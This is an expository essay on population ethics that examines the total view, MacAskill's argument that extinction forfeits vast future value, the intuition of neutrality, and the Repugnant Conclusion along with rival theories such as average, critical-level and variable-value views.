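# The total view in population ethics and MacAskill's case that extinction forfeits vast value

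## What the total view says and why it makes extinction so great a loss

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will exist, how many people there will be and how well their lives will go. Its central task is to find a population axiology, a theory of which outcomes are better when different people, or different numbers of people, exist in them. The simplest candidate is the total view, or totalism. On this view, one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains a greater sum of wellbeing. An extra happy life therefore makes the world better, even if nobody else benefits.

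William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of helping others, defended the total view in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). The view supports his position on human extinction. The death of everyone alive would be a catastrophe on almost any moral theory, but MacAskill thinks the loss of all the good lives that would otherwise have come later would be much greater.

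### Adding up lives

The sum runs over whole lifetimes. A person's lifetime wellbeing is how well their life goes for them, all told, and totalists put the zero of the scale at the neutral level: above it a life is good for the person who lives it, below it the life is bad for them. If wᵢ stands for the lifetime wellbeing of person i, the value of an outcome with n people is

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

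which is the same as the number of people multiplied by their average wellbeing.

Suppose population A has 10 million people, each at a wellbeing of 80, and population B has 15 million, each at 60. The totals are 800 million and 900 million, so B is better on the total view, although everyone in A has a better life than anyone in B. A larger population can always make up for lower wellbeing in this way. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, a hostile review of MacAskill's book, gives the example of 100 people at a wellbeing of 100, where doubling their happiness raises the total by the same amount as doubling their number.

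The ranking of A and B depends on where the zero lies. Suppose the neutral level in the example is thirty points higher than everyone assumed. The people in A are then at 50 and those in B at 30, so the totals are 500 million and 450 million, and A comes out ahead. No life has changed, and neither has the difference between any two lives. (If the populations were the same size, the shift would take the same amount off both totals and leave the ranking unchanged.) So a totalist needs a common unit for everybody and a real zero, as well as a way of telling which of two lives goes better. Philosophers have no agreed method for finding the zero.

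The total view is a claim about which outcomes are better, and it contains no rule about what anyone must do, whereas utilitarianism does. In *The New Moral Mathematics*, a review of MacAskill's book, the philosopher Kieran Setiya describes utilitarians as requiring us to maximise expected aggregate wellbeing. He argues that if 8 trillion future lives are at stake, cutting the probability of extinction by one in a million saves 8 million lives in expectation, so a utilitarian should be willing to kill a million people to achieve it, if there are no other bad effects. A totalist who also believes in a right not to be killed can accept the arithmetic and still refuse to kill. Nor does the total view by itself oblige anyone to have children. Richard Chappell, replying to Setiya in *Puzzles for Everyone*, points out that MacAskill's longtermism, which makes the long-run future a key moral priority,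 is much weaker than total utilitarianism.

Henry Sidgwick gave the view its first careful statement in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He argued that utilitarians should want the population size at which the number of people times their average happiness is greatest, even if the average would be higher in a smaller population. If adding happy people lowers the average only slightly, the total still grows. Few philosophers followed this up. In a passage that Schliesser (2023) quotes in *Good Breeding, Population Ethics and all that*, MacAskill calls secular discussion of the subject "strikingly scarce" and dates the watershed to 1984, when Derek Parfit published *Reasons and Persons*. In that book, Parfit showed that the total view leads to the Repugnant Conclusion (for any large population with excellent lives, a much larger one with lives barely worth living would be better). He did not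 endorse the total view there, and he looked for a theory that avoids this conclusion but did not find one.

### Parfit's three outcomes

The same book closes with the comparison that most later writing on extinction starts from. Parfit, as The New York Review of Books recounts, asked his readers to consider three outcomes:

1. The world stays at peace.
2. Nuclear war breaks out, and 99 percent of humanity dies.
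3. Nuclear war breaks out, and nobody survives.

Nearly everyone agrees that peace is better than a war that kills 99 percent of people, and that such a war is better than one that kills everyone. Parfit asked which of these two differences is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the 99 percent war, which accounts for almost all the deaths. He himself thought the difference between the 99 percent war and total extinction was very much greater. The Earth should stay habitable for about another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so nearly all of its history might still be to come. Schubert (2018) explained in *Psychology of existential risk* that the loss of this future mattered most to Parfit.

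At today's population, the 99 percent war would kill 7.92 billion people. Killing the remaining 80 million would add little to the death toll, but it would also prevent all their descendants from existing. If there would have been 80 trillion descendants, a figure MacAskill uses, the last one percent accounts for about ten thousand times as many lost lives as the first 99.

This reasoning assumes that the survivors rebuild. Let p be the probability that they do and F the number of future lives at stake. In expectation, the 99 percent war then means the loss of (1 − p)F future lives on top of the present ones, and killing the survivors means the loss of a further pF. If F is in the trillions, the present deaths are negligible by comparison, and Parfit's verdict holds only if p is above about one half. At p = 0.3, the 99 percent war would be a greater loss than killing the survivors, because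 it would already have eliminated most of the expected future. MacAskill is optimistic about the survivors' chances. Setiya's review, in an extract reprinted in the blog post *Population ethics*, mentions a study commissioned by MacAskill, which found that society would likely survive even a war of that size.

Setiya's judgement is the reverse of Parfit's. According to City Journal, he finds it natural to think that wiping out 99 percent of humanity is almost as bad as wiping out everyone. He can think this without doubting the size of the future if he denies that the world is worse for lacking people who never come to exist.

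In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess about what most people believe. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the 99 percent to 80 percent to make recovery more believable. Participants first ranked the three outcomes, and those who gave the expected order then said which difference was greater. Some saw the plain question, while others saw one of four variants: the victims were zebras; the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them; participants were asked to remember the long-term consequences; or humanity would have a long and wonderful future if it survived. The percentages below are the shares who thought the difference between 80 and 100 percent was greater.

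| Version of the question | British public (1,251) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People devoted to reducing existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

So Parfit was right about most people, at least when nobody prompts them. Every change of wording raised the share who sided with him, though for sterility in the American sample the rise was just short of statistical significance. Since the reminder only asked people to think about something they could have thought about anyway, its effect suggests that part of the ordinary verdict comes from not thinking about the future, rather than from a considered view that it is worth nothing.

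The answers in the bottom row don't show that participants accept the total view. The description of the wonderful future also told them that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, and a person can mind that loss without thinking that extra happy people add value. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and his co-authors asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that roughly two thirds of their American and Chinese respondents thought extinction within a century would be bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those dying. When 251 Americans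 ranked eight social issues, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth, behind law and order.

### From lost lives to astronomical waste

The argument's most extreme numbers come from Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Bostrom assumed that an advanced civilisation could settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and that the supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars. If each star can support 10 billion biological humans, it has room for 10²³ people at a time, and every second of delay in settling it loses more than 10¹³ potential lives. If computers powered by the stars can run human minds, the loss is about 10²⁹ lives per second. The second figure also assumes that simulated people have wellbeing, but Bostrom's argument works with either figure.

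One might expect him to conclude that technology should advance as fast as possible. He drew a different lesson. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything we do now could delay settlement by years or decades at most, so what matters is whether it happens at all. Bostrom reckoned that lowering existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. (An existential risk, in his usage, threatens either to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically.)

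Bostrom thought the argument didn't need the pure total view, as long as some significant part of what is good keeps adding up as the population grows. But it does need potential lives to count. For a utilitarian concerned only with people who exist now or will exist anyway, sudden extinction in 2003 would have cut some 40 years from each of about six billion lives, a loss on a similar scale to those from poverty and disease. Bostrom acknowledged that such a utilitarian might still care enormously about the cosmic future if people now alive had some chance of reaching it, and would then have a reason to want faster technological progress as well as safety.

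### MacAskill's case

The short argument for longtermism in MacAskill's book is that future people count, that there could be a lot of them, and that we can make their lives go better. Someone who sees no value in creating people could accept all of that, since it might only be advice about how to treat whoever turns up. The claim about extinction needs more. It rests on four premises:

1. A life that is good for the person who lives it adds value to the world.
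2. If humanity avoids extinction, the future could hold an enormous number of people.
3. Their lives would be good on balance.
4. Extinction would prevent those lives, and nothing of similar value would take their place.

Together, these premises imply that extinction would forfeit vast value. The total view implies premise 1 and a stronger claim, that the value grows in proportion to the number of lives.

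The number in premise 2 comes from simple division. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, and MacAskill takes a million years as the lifespan of a typical mammal species, which leaves 700,000. What We Owe The Future's *End Notes* discuss a life expectancy of 73 years. Then:

700,000 ÷ 73 ≈ 9,600 successive lifetimes

9,600 × 8 billion people ≈ 77 trillion

or 80 trillion in round figures. With a tenth of today's population the answer is 8 trillion, the number in Setiya's example. If humanity instead lasts for the 500 million years that MacAskill treats as a cautious estimate of how long the Earth will remain habitable, Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* puts the total at about 50 quadrillion.

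These figures assume that things go well, and premise 2 is only about what "could" happen. The expected number may be far smaller. Coleman and his co-authors cite a survey in which 80 specialists gave a median estimate of 6 percent for the chance of extinction this century. If the same risk recurred in every century, humanity could expect to last only another 1,600 years or so, which at today's population means around 175 billion people. This is still more than twenty times the number now alive, but far below 80 trillion. For the expected future to be as large as MacAskill describes, the risk has to fall to a very low level and stay there.

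MacAskill explicitly holds that size matters in its own right. Under the heading "Bigger Is Better" he writes that a civilisation "twice as long or twice as large is twice as good". He makes this conditional on future people being "sufficiently well-off", which Hyde leaves out when quoting the remark in *The Problem with Longtermism*. The condition matters because, on the total view, doubling the number of people while average wellbeing stays the same doubles V, whether V is positive or negative. A civilisation whose people lived below the neutral level would therefore be twice as bad when doubled in size. The word "sufficiently" also leaves room for a critical-level view, on which adding a life improves the world only if its wellbeing exceeds a set level above zero.

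Setiya rejects premise 1, and the next section tests it against the intuition of neutrality, the thought that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse in itself. The section after that covers the Repugnant Conclusion and rivals of the total view. These bear on whether value keeps pace with the numbers in premise 2, and MacAskill himself has since come to question whether it does. The section on AI covers premises 3 and 4. Parfit later wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good, and Mogensen remarks in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that this falls well short of "will". As for premise 4, MacAskill's book already considers the possibility that another intelligent species, or an AI we create, would carry on after us.

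## Whether adding a happy person makes the world better

MacAskill's case depends on the claim that a life that is good for the person who lives it adds value to the world. The philosopher Jan Narveson expressed the opposite view in 1973: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." If this view, known as the intuition of neutrality, is right, the absence of trillions of future lives would be no loss in itself. Extinction would still be terrible for the people it killed, and MacAskill accepts that a believer in neutrality could also regret the loss of future art and science.

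### Why neutrality attracts people

In *Should We Value Population?*, the philosopher John Broome (2005) uses road safety to show how deeply people hold the intuition. Safer roads save some people from an early death. Many of them then have children, who have children in turn, until the wellbeing of all these descendants far exceeds that of the people saved. Yet economists leave the descendants out when they put a value on road safety, and Broome knew of none who had counted them. A shortage of resources can't explain the omission, because a person whose life we save also goes on using resources, and we still spend heavily on keeping people alive.

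The same attitude shows in how we think about couples who choose not to have children. As Broome observes in *The Value of a Person*, few people think such a couple acts wrongly. We also think the good life their child would have had gave them no reason to have her, not even one outweighed by their own interests.

Broome allows for limits to the intuition. Adding a miserable life is bad, and some people think that adding a superb one is good. A neutral range lies between the two, though it may have no upper end.

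A person-affecting view is one possible basis for neutrality. On this view, an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone, usually someone who exists or will exist anyway. If existing is also never better for a person than not existing, then creating a happy person doesn't make the world better. But people can be neutral about how many people exist without holding a person-affecting view. They may think it better for a well-off person to exist than a different, worse-off person, and still see no added value in both existing.

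The procreation asymmetry is the claim that we have reason not to create a miserable life but no reason to create a happy one just because it would be happy. It concerns reasons for action, whereas neutrality, as Broome defines it, concerns the value of outcomes. So someone could consistently think that an extra happy child makes the world better but that nobody has a moral reason to have one.

### MacAskill's arguments against it

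Almost everyone thinks it is bad to create a person who will suffer terribly. MacAskill argues that whatever explains this should also make it good to create a person who will flourish. His opponents deny the parallel, but the argument puts some pressure on them to explain why the two cases differ. He adds that the world seems better to him with his happy nephews and nieces in it, which is weak evidence because they already exist and he is fond of them.

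MacAskill also cites a 2022 study in *Cognition*, which found that most people think it good to create happy people as well as bad to create unhappy ones. The American survey by Schubert and his co-authors supports him less, since the average answer was close to the midpoint. In his review of MacAskill, Hyde objects that what people believe cannot settle what they ought to believe. That is true, but the main reason to accept neutrality is that it seems obvious, and this reason is weaker if most people don't find it so.

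In *Puzzles for Everyone*, Chappell argues that neutrality makes utopia no better in prospect than a lifeless rock. He also argues that it would let a good enough party for everyone now alive make up for the extinction of everybody who would have come later. He asks readers who find that trade acceptable to imagine Cleopatra making it two thousand years ago. Chappell also applies neutrality within a single life, where it would mean that extra years of bliss are no improvement and an early death does no harm. His opponents can reply to this last point that a person who dies young exists and misses out on something, while nobody misses out by never existing.

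### The argument from Broome

MacAskill's main argument comes from Broome's book *Weighing Lives* (2004). In the version recounted by Wolfendale, in *The Weight of Forever*, a couple are thinking of having a child, but the woman has a vitamin deficiency. If she conceives now, the child will suffer from migraines. If she first takes supplements, she will have a different child, without migraines. Suppose the lifetime wellbeing of the first child would be 60 and that of the second 80, and that nobody else is affected. The couple have three options:

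- A: no child
- B: a child at 60
- C: a different child at 80

Suppose now that adding a happy person is exactly as good as not adding one. The argument runs:

1. B is exactly as good as A.
2. C is exactly as good as A.
3. So B and C are equally good.
4. But C is better than B.

MacAskill concludes that neutrality is false. A strict believer in person-affecting views might deny step 4, because the children in B and C are different people and C is better for neither of them. Broome's version of the argument avoids this objection by comparing two outcomes in which the *same* extra person exists at different levels of wellbeing. If a girl could have a wellbeing of 60 or 80, and everyone else would be equally well off either way, then 80 is better for her and worse for no one.

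There is therefore at most one level of wellbeing at which adding a person is exactly as good as not adding her. If that level is 60, adding a life at 80 makes the world better and adding a life at 40 makes it worse. The intuition was supposed to cover a whole range of lives, so it fails on this reading.

### Neutral as "on a par"

Setiya replies that the argument relies on a misreading of "neutral". On his reading, having a child with a good enough life is *on a par* with having none, meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. He compares this to choosing between being a philosopher and being a poet. Neither need be the better career, and a pay rise for philosophers need not make philosophy better, even though the better-paid philosopher is better off than the worse-paid one. In the same way, B and C can each be on a par with A while C is better than B. Step 3 no longer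 follows, because B and C would have to be equally good only if each were exactly equal to A.

Broome had already considered this reply, using the word "incommensurate", and he agrees that it removes the contradiction. His objection is that neutrality then becomes greedy, because adding a person can cancel out a real harm to someone else. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, gives an example with small numbers, in which levels 1 and 3 both lie in the neutral range:

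| World | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | – |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |

B only adds Cain, so it is on a par with A. C is better than B, since Cain gains two points, Eve loses one, and everyone ends up equal. If A were better than C, it would also have to be better than B, which it isn't. So A is not better than C. Yet C differs from A only in that Eve loses a quarter of her wellbeing, which is bad, and Cain is added, which is supposedly neutral. Together, these changes ought to make C worse than A.

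Broome's practical example is global warming, which he expected to kill tens of millions of people over the centuries and to change how many people ever live. We ignore the second effect because we think it is neutral. But if it is neutral in the greedy way, it may cancel the badness of the deaths, and we could no longer say that global warming is bad overall. Broome calls this conclusion absurd and gives up the intuition that adding people is neutral, though he finds it attractive.

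Rabinowicz tries to rescue the neutrality intuition by separating two senses of "neutral". Adding Cain is neutral in that it makes the world neither better nor worse, but Rabinowicz sees no reason to conclude that Cain's existence can never count against other values. He also thinks Broome's own theory has a similar problem. Broome holds that there is a single neutral level, ν, whose location is vague, and he values a world by adding up each person's wellbeing minus ν. Suppose Adam and Eve fall from 30 and 40 to 3 each, and a hundred other people are added at 3. If ν is 1, the original world is worth 68 and the new one 204. If ν is 3, the original is worth 64 and the new one 0. As long as ν might be either, Broome can't say that the change is bad.

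This seems to me a fair answer as far as consistency goes, but it gives up what made neutrality useful.

 People wanted to be able to ignore changes in population, and Rabinowicz's version doesn't let them.

### The non-identity problem

Who comes into existence depends on small accidents of timing. MacAskill notes that the sperm behind a given person had about a one in 200 million chance of fertilising the egg, so a slight delay would have produced somebody else. A large policy, such as cutting carbon emissions, changes when people meet and conceive, and after a few generations it changes who is alive. This creates what Parfit called the non-identity problem. If we pollute and our descendants live worse lives as a result, they can't complain that we made them worse off, since without the pollution they would never have existed. So on a strict person-affecting view, the pollution is no worse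 for them, even though it seems bad.

Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, objects to MacAskill's short argument for longtermism. MacAskill says that distance in time is like distance in space. Plant answers that people on the other side of the world exist whatever we do, while almost everyone in the far future is hypothetical. If a policy means that Bob will exist instead of Angela, it isn't better for Angela, who never lives, and intuitively it isn't better for Bob either, since existence is never better for a person than non-existence. Plant concludes that the premise that we can make future people's lives go better seems false, because all we can do is swap some people for others.

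MacAskill draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. He argues that we clearly can make the future better, for example by limiting climate change, so a future with happier people must be better even if they are different people. Most of us will find this more plausible than the idea that climate policy doesn't make the 23rd century better. But this argument counts against person-affecting views and doesn't refute neutrality about numbers. Ralf Bader ranks populations of the same size by their total wellbeing and treats populations of different sizes as incomparable. On his view, replacing Angela with a happier Bob is an improvement, but adding Bob to a world that already contains Angela is not.

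In a separate note, *practical reasoning*, Wolfendale (2022) rejects the inference for another reason. He points out that we can owe something to "those that come after us", whoever they turn out to be. Such a duty doesn't require us to benefit any particular person, and it gives us no reason to make sure that anyone comes after us.

### Reasons that depend on someone existing

Wolfendale answers the migraine case in a similar way. The couple may have a duty to have the child without migraines if they have a child at all. This explains why they should choose C over B without implying that they should have a child. The reply to Broome is incomplete, because his argument is about which outcome is better, and a rule about what to do doesn't settle that.

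Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, develops the idea into a theory that accounts for both halves of the asymmetry. He thinks philosophers are wrong to treat wellbeing as something to promote, so that more of it is always better. In his view, our reasons to give people wellbeing are conditional on their existence. He compares procreation to promising. We have reason to keep the promises we make, but no reason to make promises just so that we can keep them. We can avoid breaking a promise either by keeping it or by never making it. Likewise, a couple fail nobody if they have no child or have a happy one, but if they knowingly have a miserable child, they fail that child.

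By itself, this gives the couple no reason to prefer a child at 80 to a different child at 60, since both would have good lives. Frick therefore adds a requirement about which person to select when we are going to create someone. He then derives claims about which outcomes are better from claims about our reasons, and to do this he has to give up a version of the principle that how two options compare can't depend on which other options are available. Broome's argument is harder to make without that principle, because the child at 60 might compare well enough with no child when those are the only options, but badly when a child at 80 is also possible.

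Frick doesn't claim to refute people who think that happy lives add value, and says a decisive argument is unlikely in such a basic disagreement. Neutrality about creating happy people still has defenders. In *The Existence Puzzles*, reviewed by Bykvist (2024), Melinda Roberts combines it with the demand that we produce the best consequences.

### Splitting Anna

In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, a paper for the journal *Ergo*, Thornley argues that person-affecting views lose their appeal once we ask who counts as an extra person. He uses "person-affecting" broadly, for any view on which the moral importance of someone's welfare depends on whether or when they exist.

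Imagine that surgeons can divide Anna's brain and put each half into an exact copy of her body. The two resulting people, Lefty and Righty, both have her memories and character, and her stream of consciousness flows into each of them. Thornley compares these options:

| Option | Anna before the split | Lefty | Righty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 80 | – | – |
| Split A | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Split B | 10 | 90 | 10 |
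| Split C | 10 | 60 | 60 |

If Lefty and Righty are extra people, a view that forbids harming existing people for the sake of extra ones rules out Split A, because Anna drops from 80 to 70. Yet Split A looks much better for Anna. If only Lefty had survived the operation, Anna would have gained a wonderful continuation of her life, and it is hard to see how a second continuation could make her worse off. The view would then forbid what is best for Anna, the one person it is meant to protect.

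Counting Lefty and Righty at half weight doesn't help. Split C is then worth 10 + 30 + 30 = 70, less than the 80 for no split. But Split B seems better for Anna than no split, since Lefty's 90 alone more than makes up for what she loses. Split C has a higher total than Split B and a fairer distribution, so it should also be better for her than no split.

The remaining option is to count both of them in full, but then creating happy people by splitting is good, and the problems of the total view return. If we add up welfare and must do what is best, we should split a population with wonderful lives into a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living. And if humans reproduced by splitting, the present generation could have to give up nearly everything good in their lives for a less than one-in-a-million chance of a long and happy future.

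The argument convincingly shows that person-affecting views don't escape these problems in every possible case, but it is less convincing about how bad the problems are. When people sacrifice themselves for their own later continuations, the benefits go to them in every way that matters, and a defender of person-affecting views can say that this is decisive. Thornley replies that it makes little difference to him and admits that he has no further arguments on this point.

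### What the positions imply about extinction

Thornley's paper opens with a donor choosing where to give $4,500. She can give it to the Against Malaria Foundation and save a child, who will live for another 70 years, or to the Nuclear Threat Initiative and raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion. If survival would lead to 100 quadrillion good lives of 70 years each, the second gift adds ten lives in expectation, or 700 years of life. On the total view, it does ten times as much good as the first.

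On a person-affecting view, the malaria gift is clearly better, because nearly all of those 700 years would go to people who might never exist. Extinction is still bad on such a view, but only for the people it harms. Thornley isolates the value of future generations by imagining that everyone alive will have a wonderful life whatever happens, but there will be no later generations unless he scratches his finger, which hurts slightly. Scratching it would be wrong on stricter person-affecting views and merely permissible on more lenient ones. On views that accept the asymmetry, the miserable lives in a long future may even count against it, while the happy ones do not count in its favour.

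The parity reply has the odder result that survival is not always better than extinction, even when extinction cuts short the life of everyone alive. Suppose two people are alive today. If humanity survives, they live at a wellbeing of 80 and a hundred people live after them at 60. If it goes extinct, the two die early, which lowers their wellbeing to 40, and nobody follows. In a third outcome, the two live at 40 and the same hundred later people live at 65. If 60 and 65 are in the neutral range, the third outcome is on a par with extinction, since it only adds people. It is also better than the first outcome, provided that 5 extra points for each of a hundred people outweigh a loss of 40 for each of two. But then the first outcome can't be better than extinction, or the third would be too. Setiya wants to say that extinction is terrible because of the people it kills, so he has to reject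 this kind of trade-off between people or explain why neutrality isn't greedy here.

Frick argues that the asymmetry is compatible with moral concern for humanity's long-term survival, and he discusses the idea that humanity has value for its own sake. That value would be a reason against extinction, but unlike MacAskill's reason, it wouldn't obviously double if the future population doubled.

Those who give up neutrality count the lives that extinction would prevent. Thornley argues in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* that if person-affecting views are false, many of the remaining theories give us an additional, often strong, reason to prevent extinction. Broome is more cautious, suggesting that we may have no moral responsibility for population size, even if it makes the world much better or worse. His argument also leaves open where the single neutral level lies. If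 it is at zero, every life worth living adds value, as the total view implies. MacAskill, as Plant notes, allows for moral uncertainty by setting the level low but above zero, so he would still count most good lives in favour of survival. If the level is higher than the wellbeing most future people would have, their absence would make the world better.

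## The Repugnant Conclusion and the alternatives to the total view

On the total view, an extra good life adds exactly its own wellbeing to the total, however many people already exist. Ten billion people at a wellbeing of 100 have a total of 1 trillion, and 11 trillion people at 0.1 have a total of 1.1 trillion. The larger population is therefore better on this view, although its members have lives barely worth living. This is the Repugnant Conclusion, and MacAskill accepts it in *What We Owe the Future*. He argues for it without assuming the total view, using three premises that many people would accept without having any theory of population.

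### From ten billion excellent lives to Z

Grilo (2022), in *What is your confidence in the premises of the Repugnant Conclusion?*, quotes the premises from the book. In slightly shorter form they are:

- **Dominance addition.** If everyone in a population becomes better off, and extra people with positive wellbeing come into existence as well, the world is better.
- **Non-anti-egalitarianism.** Of two populations of the same size, one is better than the other if its average and total wellbeing are higher and everyone in it is equally well off.
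- **Transitivity.** If one world is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.

Now compare three worlds:

| World | People | Total (billions) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 10 billion at 101 and 10 billion at 1 | 1,020 | 51 |
| B | 20 billion at 60 | 1,200 | 60 |

A+ is better than A by dominance addition, since the original people each gain a point and the added people have lives worth living, if only just. B is better than A+ by non-anti-egalitarianism. So B is better than A by transitivity.

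We can repeat these steps with B as the new starting point. Each round raises everyone's wellbeing by 1 percent, doubles the population by adding people at 1 percent of the previous level, and then sets everyone's wellbeing at 60 percent of that previous level. After ten rounds, there are about 10 trillion people at a wellbeing of 0.6, and by transitivity this world, Z, is better than A.

The total view implies all three premises, so anyone who rejects one of them has to reject the total view. Grilo points out that a person can accept all three without being a totalist. The levelling step looks the most suspicious, since it takes 41 points from each of the original ten billion people. A reader replying to Grilo defends such steps by breaking them into smaller ones. The reader argues that we should surely lower one very happy person from 1,000 to 999 if this lifts a thousand others from 0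 to 1. Repeating this a thousand times, with a different thousand people each time, leaves the happy person at 0 and a million others at 1.

Parfit's original puzzle, the Mere Addition Paradox, used a weaker premise. Rocché states it in *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction* as the claim that adding people with positive wellbeing does not make an outcome worse if no one else is affected. MacAskill's version is harder to reject because the people who already exist also gain. But someone who thinks adding mediocre lives can make a world much worse has no obvious reason to think that one extra point of wellbeing for everybody else must make up for it.

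Yew-Kwang Ng (1989) and Gustaf Arrhenius (2000) proved that no theory, including any that nobody has thought of yet, can satisfy all the principles on various lists of plausible ones. Some of Arrhenius's theorems use the principle that a theory should avoid the Very Repugnant Conclusion, on which a world of terrible lives plus enough lives barely worth living is better than a world of excellent ones. Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion therefore doesn't end the difficulty. Greaves (2017), in *Population axiology*, concludes that choosing a theory seems to come down to choosing which intuition to give up. Knutsson (2024), however, doesn't think population ethics is especially difficult.

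### How much the conclusion counts against a theory

MacAskill calls his premises "close to indisputable". Hyde objects that their plausibility is what makes the paradox a paradox, and is no reason to accept its conclusion. Hyde is right that plausible premises create the problem, but they are also evidence for the conclusion. Since the premises and the intuition against Z can't all be true, it makes sense to reject whichever has the least support. Michael Huemer argues in *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) that the intuition has the least support, because there are several arguments against it, various distortions may explain it, and the theories designed to accommodate it have consequences that are harder to believe.

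In 2021 MacAskill and 28 other academics, including Zuber and Venkatesh, published a joint statement, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, in the journal *Utilitas*. They agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. They also agree that the number of plausible principles implying it is no reason to doubt that ethics exists or is coherent, and that a theory's other properties also matter and may be decisive. The signatories neither endorse nor oppose the conclusion or total utilitarianism, and they take no position on whether avoiding the conclusion counts in a theory's favour.

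They reached these claims for different reasons. Some distrust the intuition because nobody can picture trillions of people, because we imagine living in each population and prefer A, or because we may picture a life "barely worth living" as a bad one. Others doubt that the idea of a life worth living is clear enough to support the argument, or think that no real choice will ever include Z. Zuber and colleagues add that Parfit, late in his career, called it a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions are implausible. But he was still looking for a way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Fanciullo's *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion* reports that Parfit proposed that populations which differ in quality are often only imprecisely comparable, which would block the argument for Z without giving up transitivity. Fanciullo thinks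 this proposal has objectionable implications of its own.

Plant worries that MacAskill's mention of the statement could make readers think philosophers have reluctantly agreed to accept the total view, when many still reject it outright. But MacAskill describes the statement accurately and writes in the book that philosophers still disagree deeply about population ethics. The statement removes a quick reason to dismiss the total view but doesn't give a reason to believe it.

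### Refusing the first step

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, considers a similar chain of worlds and would refuse the first step, keeping World A. He admits that this feels like giving up some wellbeing, because the first step looks so obviously better than World A. With the numbers above, he would be turning down a gain for ten billion people, along with ten billion lives that are good for those who live them.

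Alexander says that if he had to state a principle, it would be that creating people with positive but below-average wellbeing is neutral to slightly bad. This implies that very poor people do something slightly wrong by having children, but that doesn't trouble him because he thinks the parents' joy more than makes up for it. If somebody derived a terrible result from his principle, he would switch to another, and if every principle led to something terrible, he would refuse to extend any of them to infinity. He concedes that this is "anti-intellectual".

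This is a sensible policy for someone who can foresee the whole chain, but it doesn't settle whether A+ is better than A when no further switch is available. Alexander's own intuition is that A+ is better. Michael St. Jules, in a reply to Grilo, suggests a more systematic version, on which A+ is better than A if these are the only options, but worse if B is also available, because the newcomers at 1 could then have been at 60 and we would owe them that. Frick's theory of procreation must also let the comparison depend on what other options are available. Grilo answers that moving from A to A+ benefits existing people and adds some good lives, and that neither change becomes less good because B is possible.

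### Averages, thresholds and diminishing returns

On the **average view**, one world is better than another if its average wellbeing is higher. This makes A better than Z, as most people want. But it also implies that adding people in torment can improve a world, which few people can believe. If five billion people live in torment at −100, adding five billion more at −90 raises the average to −95.

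The average view doesn't entirely avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose a trillion people exist at a wellbeing of 0 whatever we do. If we add ten billion people at 100, the average rises to 0.990. If we add a thousand trillion at 1, it rises to 0.999. By this standard, adding the vast population with poor lives is better. Zuber and colleagues mention results of this kind as a reason not to hold the Repugnant Conclusion against the total view in particular.

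A **critical-level view** subtracts a fixed amount c from each person's wellbeing before adding up:

V = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c)

With c at 10, lives at 0.6 make the world worse, and no number of them can outweigh A. The problem is that the view also implies it would be better to create ten people who suffer than a hundred whose lives are worth living. Adding 100 people at 5 changes the value by 100 × (5 − 10) = −500, while adding 10 people at −20 changes it by only 10 × (−20 − 10) = −300.

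A version of the Repugnant Conclusion survives as well, since more than 900 billion people at 11 would be better than ten billion at 100. Raising c means the lives in the larger population must be better, but it also makes the comparison with suffering worse. At a critical level of 50, adding 100 people at 40 would be worse than adding 10 at −20.

**Variable-value views**, which Ng and Thomas Hurka developed, give extra people diminishing value. In the simplest version, the value of a world is its average wellbeing multiplied by a function of its population size that keeps rising but never passes a ceiling. For example, if the function is n/(n + 10), where n is the population in billions, World A is worth 100 × 10/20 = 50, while a world of people with wellbeing 0.6 is worth less than 0.6, however large it grows.

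The drawback is that the value of new lives depends on people who have nothing to do with them. A billion new people at a wellbeing of 50 add about 4.5 to the value of an otherwise empty universe. If ten billion people at 100 already live on a distant planet, the newcomers add exactly nothing. If 40 billion people at 100 live there instead, the newcomers lower the value of the universe from 80 to about 79.4. The newcomers' lives are the same in each case, and they never meet the people on the other planet.

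Most philosophers want a theory to be *separable*, meaning that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better. But Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson proved that, given some technical assumptions, only critical-level views have this property. The total view is the critical-level view with the level set at zero. Anyone who rejects all critical-level views therefore has to accept that unaffected people can sometimes make a difference to which option is better.

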